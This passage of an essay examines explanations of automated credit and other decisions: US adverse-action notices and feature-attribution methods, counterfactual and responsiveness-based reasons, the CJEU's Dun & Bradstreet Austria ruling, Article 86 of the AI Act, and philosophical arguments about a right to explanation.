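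The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a briefing from the law firm Husch Blackwell. On 29 October, lawyers for the plaintiffs announced a suit against the rule in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

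Notices cannot replace the effects test. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A lender that truthfully gives "rental history" as a reason has met its duty to explain, but the applicant cannot tell from her letter whether that factor excludes far more black applicants than white ones.

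### One applicant and three explanations

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give a small example that shows how much depends on the method a lender uses to choose its reasons. A model refuses an applicant, here called Ana, who is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. For people of her age, it decides as follows:

| Number of loans | Without a guarantor | With a guarantor |
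|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refused (Ana) | Approved |
| 2 | Approved | Approved |
| 1 | Refused | Approved |
| 0 | Approved | Approved |

Lenders commonly score features with an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME and list the ones with the highest scores. In Ana's case, suppose also that the model approves everyone over 30 and that the lender compares her with an approved 40-year-old who has one loan and no guarantor. One way to score the features is to switch them from the 40-year-old's values to Ana's one at a time, note which switch turns approval into refusal, and average over all possible orders. In every order, the refusal comes when the age changes, so age gets a score of 1, while the loans and the guarantor get 0.

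The notice would give age as the only reason. ECOA permits lenders to consider age in certain credit scoring systems, so this reason could be lawful, and it correctly identifies the difference between Ana and the 40-year-old. But it doesn't help her get a loan this year. She may conclude from the zeros that nothing else matters, even though a guarantor would get her the loan at once.

A counterfactual explanation might be "With two loans instead of three, you would have been approved." This is true and much more useful. But if Ana repays two loans to be safe, she will have one left, and the model will refuse her again.

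Cheon and colleagues propose a third method, which asks how often changing a feature would reverse the decision. The responsiveness score of feature $j$ is the share of its permitted changes that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{x' \in R_j(x) : f(x') = 1\}\right|}{\left|R_j(x)\right|}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $R_j(x)$ contains every version of the data she could reach by changing feature $j$, and $f(x') = 1$ means the model approves version $x'$. If a feature cannot change, its score is 0. Ana could have two, one or no loans, and the model would approve her in two of these three cases, so the score for loans is 2/3. The guarantor scores 1 and age scores 0. A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age.

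Someone has to decide which changes to permit, and Cheon and colleagues use only constraints that hold for everyone. For instance, a person cannot become younger, have a negative number of late payments, or both own and rent the same home. They also include changes that necessarily follow from others, such as getting three years older while adding three years to a credit history. When a feature has too many possible values to check, they take a random sample.

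The score gives every permitted change the same weight, as if people picked one at random, but Ana would find it much easier to repay one loan than three. Cheon and colleagues suggest adjusting the score for the difficulty of each change, which would require the lender to know a good deal about her circumstances. Even then, a notice that lists only "number of loans" would not warn her against stopping after she repays one.

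### How often notices offer no way forward

Cheon and colleagues use the term "reasons without recourse" for a notice that lists real influences on a decision, none of which would reverse it if changed. To find out how common such notices are, they trained models on three public datasets: home equity credit data from the scoring company FICO (5,842 people), German credit records (1,000 people) and a set called Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people). They then generated a notice for each person a model refused, listing up to four features.

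The table gives results for logistic regression (LR) models, which add up weighted inputs, and XGBoost (XGB) models, which combine many decision trees. All figures are percentages of refused applicants. The last two columns show the share whose notice listed no feature that would have reversed the decision by itself.

| Dataset and model | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No change works | SHAP notice fails | SHAP notice limited to changeable features fails |
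|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, LR | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| FICO, XGB | 25.3 | 21.6 | 53.1 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| German, LR | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| German, XGB | 68.2 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 99.1 | 67.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit, LR | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 33.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGB | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 43.3 | 30.6 |

The failure rates are partly due to the models rather than the explanations. With the first FICO model, 59% of refused applicants could not get approval by changing any single feature, so at least 59% of notices would fail by this measure with any explanation method. Among the other 41%, SHAP named at least one feature that would have worked for 55%. Limiting SHAP to changeable features raised this to 72%. For LR, the same limit raised the share from 0% to 47% with the German data and from 73% to 92% with Give Me Some Credit. This simple filter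 therefore prevents many of the avoidable failures, but with the German data SHAP still names no feature that would have worked for most of the people a notice could have helped.

The measure also underrates notices for applicants who need to change several things. A notice that names two features could help an applicant a great deal if changing both would reverse the refusal, but the measure counts it as a failure because changing either one alone would not.

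Every feature in a notice based on responsiveness scores passes the test by construction, because the test is whether the score is above zero. No borrowers took part, so the study shows how the models would respond to changes, not whether anyone would make them. Even the 41% is optimistic, because someone who could get a loan by doubling her income counts as having a way forward even if she has no prospect of doing so.

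Cheon and colleagues also examined whether notices contain enough detail, using a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact amounts in place of broad categories. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. An XGBoost model would approve her if she reduced this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would be approved only if she earned at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME notices contained even one feature that met three conditions: changing it alone would reverse the decision, any change beyond some threshold would also reverse it, and the change had to be in the direction people would expect. No notice contained only features that met all three.

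Regulation B permits the lender to write only "income" in such a letter. Almost anyone who read that would try to earn more, which would hurt the chances of the applicant with an income of 4,100, even though the reason is accurate. A more detailed letter would show her that she needs to earn less, which is more useful for getting the loan but absurd as financial advice. The sensible remedy is to fix the model, which lenders can do during training, for example by requiring that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

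### Three aims for counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell did most to popularise counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They were writing about European data protection law, but their proposal fits credit notices well. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change to get a better result in future under the current model.

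The explanation "With two loans instead of three, you would have been approved" helps with each aim. Ana learns that the number of loans mattered to her result. If she repaid the third loan last month, she can object that the lender's records are out of date. Otherwise, she can try repaying a loan and applying again. The lender can give this explanation without revealing how the model works, and Ana needs no technical knowledge to understand it.

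The third aim has drawn the most criticism. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan objected in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a change in a model's inputs may not correspond to any particular action in a person's life, and that actions can have effects the explanation ignores. Suppose a lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan if she earned £3,000 more a year. She moves to a better-paid job, which resets "years in current job" to zero, and the model refuses her again. Or she takes a second job and gets the loan, but has to drop out of college. The explanation was then true of the model but left out the effect that mattered most to her.

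An input can also change while the person's real situation stays the same. Suppose a model favours people with low card balances, and Ana borrows from her brother for a week to clear her card before she applies again. The lender reverses its decision, so by the usual definition she has obtained recourse, but she is no more able to repay the loan. She may end up with a debt she cannot afford. If many applicants do the same, card balances will stop predicting repayment and the lender will probably change the model, so the advice will no longer work for anyone.

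Responsiveness scores deal with only part of this problem. Cheon and colleagues can include a side effect if it is certain, such as getting older while waiting. It is much less certain whether a particular person would lose her seniority by changing jobs, and they acknowledge that such causal assumptions are hard to check for an individual. Their scores also describe the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time she applies again.

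Some researchers propose explanations that go further than counterfactuals by recommending specific steps. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) call these "directive" explanations in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision, and they developed a seven-question test of actionability. In two studies, 165 online participants read invented cases about loans and about employees likely to resign, and found directive explanations the most actionable.

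That result is unsurprising, since directive explanations list the steps to take. Singh and colleagues also stress that they measured only *perceived* actionability, as nobody in the studies had to carry out the advice. Their definition of actionability covers only part of what credit notices are for. A letter that let a woman prove that a bank had refused her because of her sex would count as actionable only if it also helped her get the decision changed. The pragmatic criterion is broader, because a complaint that protects later applicants can also be a valuable action.

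### When two true reasons point in different directions

*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) shows how a helpful counterfactual explanation can conceal discrimination. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been a man. The explanation gives her a salary to work towards but no reason to suspect that a man would not need to earn as much.

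A system that lists only changeable features would always make the same omission, because it would automatically exclude sex, race and age. This is a serious problem if lenders write credit notices from responsiveness scores alone. Cheon and colleagues present their method as a way to comply with the regulations, but if age was a principal reason for refusing Ana, the official commentary does not allow the lender to leave it out. Cheon and colleagues also suggest withholding explanations from people who could do nothing to reverse their result, and alerting developers or regulators instead. A US lender could not withhold explanations under the present rules, because these applicants have the same right to specific reasons as everyone else.

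A reason that a person cannot change may still be useful to her. In another example from Cheon and colleagues, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. A list of changes that would help a 62-year-old get a loan would be empty. But if her refusal letter gives age as the reason, she knows not to spend two years building up her savings for this lender. She can apply elsewhere, or ask a lawyer whether the lender may use age in this way.

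The statements "earn more" and "you are a woman" are both faithful to the model that refused the woman a loan, and both are useful, but for different purposes. The difficulty is in serving both purposes with one short list, not in choosing between usefulness and faithfulness. Asher and colleagues therefore require an explanation to resolve whatever puzzled the person who asked and to reveal any bias that might be unfair to her.

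A lender could meet both requirements with two lists, one headed "Why we refused you" and the other "What would have changed our decision". Ana's letter would give her age in the first list and the guarantor in the second. The letter would be longer, and the CFPB's advice about four reasons suggests that people may not read long letters carefully. Still, two short lists are probably easier to use than a single list that leaves the reader to guess which items she is supposed to act on.

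The pragmatic criterion can support this solution, but only if someone includes detecting discrimination among the explanation's purposes. An applicant who wants a car loan may not care about that purpose, and a lender has reasons to avoid it. For credit, Congress has included it by law. In fields without such a law, a designer who asked applicants what they wanted might well produce the misleading letter about the €100,000 salary.

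### What "accurate" leaves open

One might hope to avoid these questions by requiring lenders to give whichever reasons are most faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues show that this does not settle the choice, because standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

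Here $s(x)$ is the strength of the model's support for its decision, and $R$ is the set of features the explanation names. In $x^{R}$, only those features keep the applicant's values, while in $x^{\setminus R}$, those features are removed or reset. An explanation does well on sufficiency if the first difference is small, because the named features alone are nearly enough to produce the result. It does well on comprehensiveness if the second difference is large, because the result depends on those features.

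Suppose a biased model adds 4 points towards refusal if the applicant is a woman *or* has a low income, and 1 point if she has recently applied for a lot of credit. All three are true of one applicant, so her total is 5. Resetting a feature means giving it the value of an approved man with a high income and no recent applications:

| Reason named | Points if only this feature is kept | Points if only this feature is reset |
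|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4 | 5 |
| Recent applications | 1 | 4 |

"Sex" is the more faithful reason by sufficiency, because it accounts for 4 of the 5 points by itself. "Recent applications" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because resetting her sex makes no difference while her income is low. An applicant who wants to know which single change would improve her score needs to be told "recent applications". A regulator needs to be told "sex", because this model would penalise any woman, whatever her income.

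Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the tests check different claims, not because of measurement error. A bare list of features does not specify which claim it makes. For this applicant, "Your sex was enough to lower your score by 4 points" is true, but "you would have done better as a man" is false. Which claim a notice should make depends on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. So faithfulness also depends in a limited way on purpose, which determines the claim to test, while the model determines whether that claim is true.

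They apply this argument to a procedure for writing credit notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among groups of related features, and reports those with the largest shares. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. (The points are log-odds, a scale on which many models add up risk.)

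| Factor | Share under the procedure | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for her use of credit were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Splitting the joint effect is a defensible way to apportion responsibility for the score, because it avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but it puts the factors in the wrong order for someone who wants to find errors in her file.

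Reporting the effect of changing each factor separately would not always be better. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the applicant would learn about neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the treatment of joint effects open, but they think more firmly that the reference profile should be close to the approval line. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their own illustration uses a profile at a favourable level on every measure. An applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, which may differ from where she fell short of an excellent borrower.

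### Choosing the convenient explanation

When several explanations are true, a lender can pick the one that suits it. The official commentary leaves room for this, because it accepts various methods of selecting reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. With these invented scores, the two methods give different results:

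| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points behind on credit history and 10 behind on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 behind on income and 5 behind on credit history. Suppose the lender knows that credit history counts heavily against young people and recent immigrants, and would prefer not to draw attention to it. The lender can put income at the top of the list by comparing her with all applicants, without stating anything false. A notice with four reasons might include both factors, but a lender whose model has dozens of inputs has many more ways to keep one off the list.

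Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that this kind of ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. A lender can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Its staff may try several methods and keep the one that leads to the fewest complaints. That method might produce fewer complaints because applicants understand its reasons better, or because its reasons give them nothing to complain about, and the lender has little incentive to find out which.

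Faithfulness alone does not protect applicants here, because each candidate explanation is accurate about something. The pragmatic criterion rules out some of them, because applicants must be able to use the reasons they receive to find errors, improve their chances or detect discrimination. But if lenders apply the criterion themselves, they can still decide how much weight to give each purpose. It would be safer to make lenders choose a method and a reference group before they see any results, use them for every applicant, and disclose them to a regulator that can run the model and compare the alternatives.

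Cheon and colleagues would rely mainly on audits of the whole model to detect discrimination, so that notices could focus on recourse. Audits are better at finding patterns that no single applicant could see. But US lenders have less reason to look for unintended discrimination now that the CFPB has abandoned the effects test. The campaign group Better Markets also complains that the federal regulator of national banks overlooks fair-lending risks in its guidance on AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). If nobody carries out the audits, listing only changeable features in a notice removes one of the few remaining ways to detect discrimination.

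From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

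An applicant who sees all her data can spot a wrong figure for her credit use even if the lender's method ranks it fifth, so showing her everything is better for correcting errors than giving her any four reasons. But it does not tell her which entries affected the decision. Cheon and colleagues' version of the FICO data has 43 features per person, and an applicant who wants to improve her chances would have to guess which to work on.

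## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

US credit notices are partly meant to help applicants do better next time, while the European Union's right to an explanation mainly helps people object. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her not creditworthy enough.

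The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. This right covers CK's case even though the phone company made the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a 2023 ruling established that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

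D&B sent CK a score and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score showed that her credit standing was very good, even though she had been refused the contract. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to disclose more. D&B went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, then decided that D&B had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what she was entitled to know. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after D&B had lost.

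An example with invented figures shows why "equal weight" explains so little. Suppose D&B gives each applicant up to 100 points for each of four factors and rejects anyone whose average is below 50. CK gets 70 points for her age, 10 for her address, 60 for her sex and 40 for how long she has lived there:

$$\frac{70 + 10 + 60 + 40}{4} = 45$$

The four factors have equal weight for every applicant, including one with an average of 95, so CK can't tell from the weights that her address earned only 10 points. She therefore has no reason to check whether D&B has her old address, or to object that her neighbourhood is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills.

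The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least the data it had used, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

### What the Court required

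The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the official versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

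The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. The Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use these rights effectively. CK could not use them effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that lawyers had disputed this for years.

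D&B therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how D&B used that data. D&B can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. It also can't just send her a formula or describe every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

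The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. In the invented example, D&B could give this kind of counterfactual explanation by telling CK that she would have passed if she had lived in a district worth 30 points.

The Court also dealt with the contradiction between the good score that D&B had sent and the bad rating that the phone company had apparently received. If the Vienna court confirms that they differed, CK can demand the real credit profile, and D&B must explain how it produced that profile.

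A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

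### How far this is the pragmatic criterion in law

The Court based what D&B must explain on what CK should be able to do, which is how the pragmatic criterion works. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues more generally in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that a right to an explanation is meaningful only to the extent that people can use the information effectively. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that someone with a right to have errors corrected needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors affected the decision.

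The law nevertheless differs from the criterion in several ways. The Court requires faithfulness in every case, since D&B must describe what it actually did, whereas the criterion requires it only where the explanation's purpose calls for it. When the purpose is to contest a decision, the two standards require much the same, because CK could hardly object to a bad rating when the only one she had was good.

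CK also doesn't have to show that she will use the explanation. BEUC says people can choose what to do with an explanation, as long as it at least enables them to exercise their other rights. It cites another CJEU ruling that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. This is compatible with the pragmatic criterion, because correctly concluding that a complaint would fail is also a valuable inference and could save CK years of litigation.

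The criterion is stricter about results than the CJEU's ruling. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision in a "real, profound and promising way". The CJEU instead said "effectively" and described what information a company must give and in what form, so a company can probably comply without checking whether its explanations help anyone to object. The counterfactual the CJEU suggested might not help enough. As with refused loans, a true statement about CK's address could hide discrimination.

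The Court's reason for rejecting a bare formula depends on who reads the formula. CK might not understand it, but an adviser could use it, together with her input values, to find a mistake within minutes. Giving CK a short explanation and her adviser a technical one would serve the purpose better than either alone. The Court does not forbid providing both, but it considers only what CK herself can understand.

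It is also unclear how CK could check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone noticing. The CJEU pointed out that people may check their own data, but did not say that an explanation must contain enough for them to verify it. If D&B claims secrecy, CK has to rely on an authority or a judge to check the explanation, and the Vienna judge had already needed an expert.

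### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's website, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

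The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those "based solely on automated processing". Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when an employee makes the final decision after seeing the system's output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that interpret Article 86 in light of CK's case. Under its reading, an explanation should show people whether the organisation may have broken the AI Act, for example by failing to have a human supervise the system, so that they can complain to the authorities. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, on the website of Austria's Sozialministerium, similarly describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action. BEUC's reading is sensible, but Article 86 doesn't mention complaints,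 so the Commission or the courts would have to adopt it.

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this date. Those amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. People can therefore count on Article 86 only from December 2027.

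Even then, if a system was on the market before that date, the Act generally applies to the organisations that use it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps an old credit model unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

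Legal rights do not settle whether people are morally owed explanations. Jongepier and Keymolen note in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have written much less about why AI decisions should be explainable than about how to explain them. Kate Vredenburgh gives one of the most detailed answers to the first question in *The Right to Explanation*. She holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no intolerable burden on anyone affected.

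The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities:

- **Representation** is the ability to influence what the rules are.
- **Agency** is the ability to plan one's behaviour around the rules.
- **Accountability** is the ability to have mistakes and unfairness corrected.

These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that give others power over them. Vredenburgh illustrates this with Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't show that he is innocent.

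Vredenburgh argues that people are owed the information they need to advocate for themselves. To influence a rule or challenge its application, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcomes the rule rewards, such as repaying loans. She distinguishes this causal knowledge from a counterfactual about the model, from which applicants might learn only how to look like better borrowers.

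She anticipates the objection that people need only evidence of unfairness. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone rejected for a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this assumption is doubtful. Hearing the employer's reason for using the score would give her something to dispute.

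Cost is a harder problem, because personal explanations for everyone would be expensive and a simple explanation may be too vague to use. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts, much as welfare offices have caseworkers. Knowing the general rules can be enough. The Australian government's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. It therefore credited seasonal workers with income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and they received false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing the details of their own cases.

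This works when a rule is wrong for a whole group. It would have helped CK less, because a correct description of D&B's general method would not have revealed that the company had sent her one score and apparently used another. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations, though, when a decision is important enough, as with US credit notices.

### Someone who can do nothing with the answer

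All three abilities concern things people do, so Vredenburgh's argument is largely about use. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank patients for liver transplants, and a patient, Leo, is too low on the list to get one. He can't change his age or his blood results. The hospital has no appeals process, and he will die before anyone could change the rules. He asks why he was ranked so low.

Vredenburgh could say that Leo has the right because patients in general need it, just as defendants keep their right to a lawyer even when their case is hopeless. If a hospital could withhold explanations from anyone it considered helpless, it would soon consider many patients helpless. She also thinks an explanation does little without other rights, such as a right to appeal, so Leo has good reason to complain that there is no appeals process. But on this view the hospital owes Leo an explanation because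 of what explanations do for other people, and it seems more natural to say that it owes him one for his own sake.

Several accounts support this thought. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023) that people who make important decisions about others owe them due consideration. If the hospital's staff don't know what the model responds to, they may be unable to tell whether they have given proper weight to the facts about Leo. This is a strong reason against using an opaque model, whether or not Leo could do anything about the result. However, due consideration seems to require mainly that the *staff* understand the model, and they could consider Leo's case carefully without telling him anything.

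Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue from procedural fairness in *"Just" accuracy?*, which also discusses liver transplants. They accept that a more accurate model may save more lives with the same number of livers, so accuracy matters most if justice is only about outcomes. But they think a fair procedure must also be transparent, avoid bias and hold someone accountable, all of which requires explainability. They argue that patients are owed explanations because decisions about their health need justification and must not be arbitrary.

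Two of these three requirements concern what people can use explanations to do, which is to find bias and hold decision-makers responsible. An auditor could do both without Leo. The third requirement, justification, applies to him more directly because it still holds if the auditor finds nothing wrong.

A third argument appeals to public justification, the idea that institutions may exercise power over people only for reasons those people could accept. Since a transplant decision affects Leo's vital interests, the hospital would owe him reasons, and some philosophers conclude that it must use explainable AI. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejects that conclusion, arguing that the public is owed at most reasons why the use of AI is permitted. The hospital could say that the model saves more patients than the old ranking did, and that a public body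 approved it after independent tests. These may be good reasons to use the model even if nobody can explain it.

This objection succeeds against the demand for explainable models, but it only partly answers Leo, who may accept that the hospital should use the model and still want to know what put him below the next patient. Vredenburgh asks for less than a public justification, which would require reasons that every citizen should find acceptable. The hospital would only need to give the relevant rule and some account of why it was appropriate to apply it.

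### Is judging fairness a use?

A defender of the pragmatic criterion can reply that these accounts also describe inferences worth enabling. Leo wants to judge whether the hospital treated him fairly. Nyrup and Robinson's definition covers inferences that lead to no action, so an explanation can be good for Leo even if he doesn't act on it.

With this reply, the criterion might not rule anything out. If the purpose were simply for Leo to have received an explanation, anything the hospital told him would achieve it. This would be a version of the objection that anything can explain anything.

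Judging fairness is a more demanding purpose. An explanation enables Leo to do this only if he would reach a different conclusion in a case where the hospital had been unfair. Researchers could give patients explanations of fair and unfair decisions and calculate

$$P(\text{judges it fair} \mid \text{fair}) - P(\text{judges it fair} \mid \text{unfair})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sympathetic letter about the shortage of livers convinces 90% of patients that the decision was fair, whether or not it was. The letter doesn't help patients judge the decision, because it convinces them equally often in both cases. Suppose a second letter gives the main reasons for the ranking and how far the patient was from getting a liver, and convinces 90% of patients when the decision was fair but only 40% when it was not. That difference of 50 percentage points makes the second letter better,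 although it may comfort fewer people.

A well-meant lie fails the same test. If the hospital treated Leo fairly but gave him a false reason, he might correctly conclude that the decision was fair, but only by luck, because the hospital could have told him the same thing after an unfair decision. The criterion therefore remains meaningful if someone specifies the inference in advance and an explanation can fail to enable it.

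However, the reply does not show why the hospital owes Leo anything. Suppose an independent auditor has already told him everything he needs to judge the decision. By the pragmatic criterion, an explanation from the hospital would add nothing, but the hospital still owes him one if he has a claim to be answered by those who made the decision. Or suppose a doctor would need an hour to explain the ranking properly, and could spend that hour treating someone else. If the explanation matters only because it lets Leo make a correct judgement in the last week of his life, its value may be small compared with the treatment, yet we don't usually think a right can be outweighed so easily.

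The pragmatic criterion is therefore more convincing as a test of whether an explanation is good enough than as an account of why anyone is owed one. Due consideration or fairness may give the hospital a duty to explain, and the criterion can then show whether its letter fulfils that duty. The criterion doesn't settle whether such duties exist, and someone who thinks that only consequences matter could reject them and accept that Leo has no claim once an explanation would do no good.

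### The case against a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations can have important moral functions, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They want a more precise account of when and why explanations matter.

The pragmatic criterion supports part of this, since audits can be better than individual letters at detecting discrimination. Vredenburgh also grants that it is sometimes better to change an institution so that people have less need to defend themselves within it. In CK's case, one could ask whether a phone company should require a credit assessment for a €10 contract. Letting customers pay in advance would have solved her immediate problem without any explanation.

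But these are reasons to limit the right rather than abandon it. CK could not have known that an audit was necessary until she learned that her two scores differed, and she learned this only because she insisted on an answer. It is also not obvious that explanations are infeasible in cases like hers, since D&B invoked trade secrecy to avoid explaining the score and did not claim that nobody could explain it. The objection is stronger for models that even their developers can't explain. A general right would force institutions that use such models to either give them up or give people a simplified explanation that may be wrong.

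### When a request is really a challenge

Some people who ask for an explanation have already decided that something is wrong. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, suggest that a patient whose doctor has used advice from an AI system may ask "Why do you think I have this disease?" for one of several reasons. She may want to know how certain the diagnosis is before she agrees to treatment. She may be surprised, perhaps because her neighbour has the same symptoms but a different diagnosis. Or she may suspect that the system is biased, or that its developer has a financial interest in the result.

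A correct answer can fail to tell people what they wanted to know. If a patient asks why her ultrasound scan needed a contrast agent, a doctor might explain that the agent reflects sound and makes blood flow visible. But the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctor suspected cancer. Similarly, a list of the features a model uses to diagnose a disease will not reassure someone who suspects that the model works badly for people of her ethnic group. She needs to know whether anyone has tested this.

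Ploug and Holm argue that patients who are suspicious of a result often want an explanation and an effective way to contest the result, such as a second opinion. They add that an XAI method's output will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting. Those grounds usually concern her own case, and the relevant facts are often not about the model's inner workings.

That is plausible for many patients, but Ploug and Holm did not study how patients react. One of their examples also suggests that XAI can matter more than they acknowledge. In it, a doctor tells a patient that a certain test result is important to the system's diagnosis, and the patient knows that she has never had that test. The explanation gives her an excellent reason to object. CK's request was similar. She probably already thought the refusal was wrong, but she needed the details to show why.

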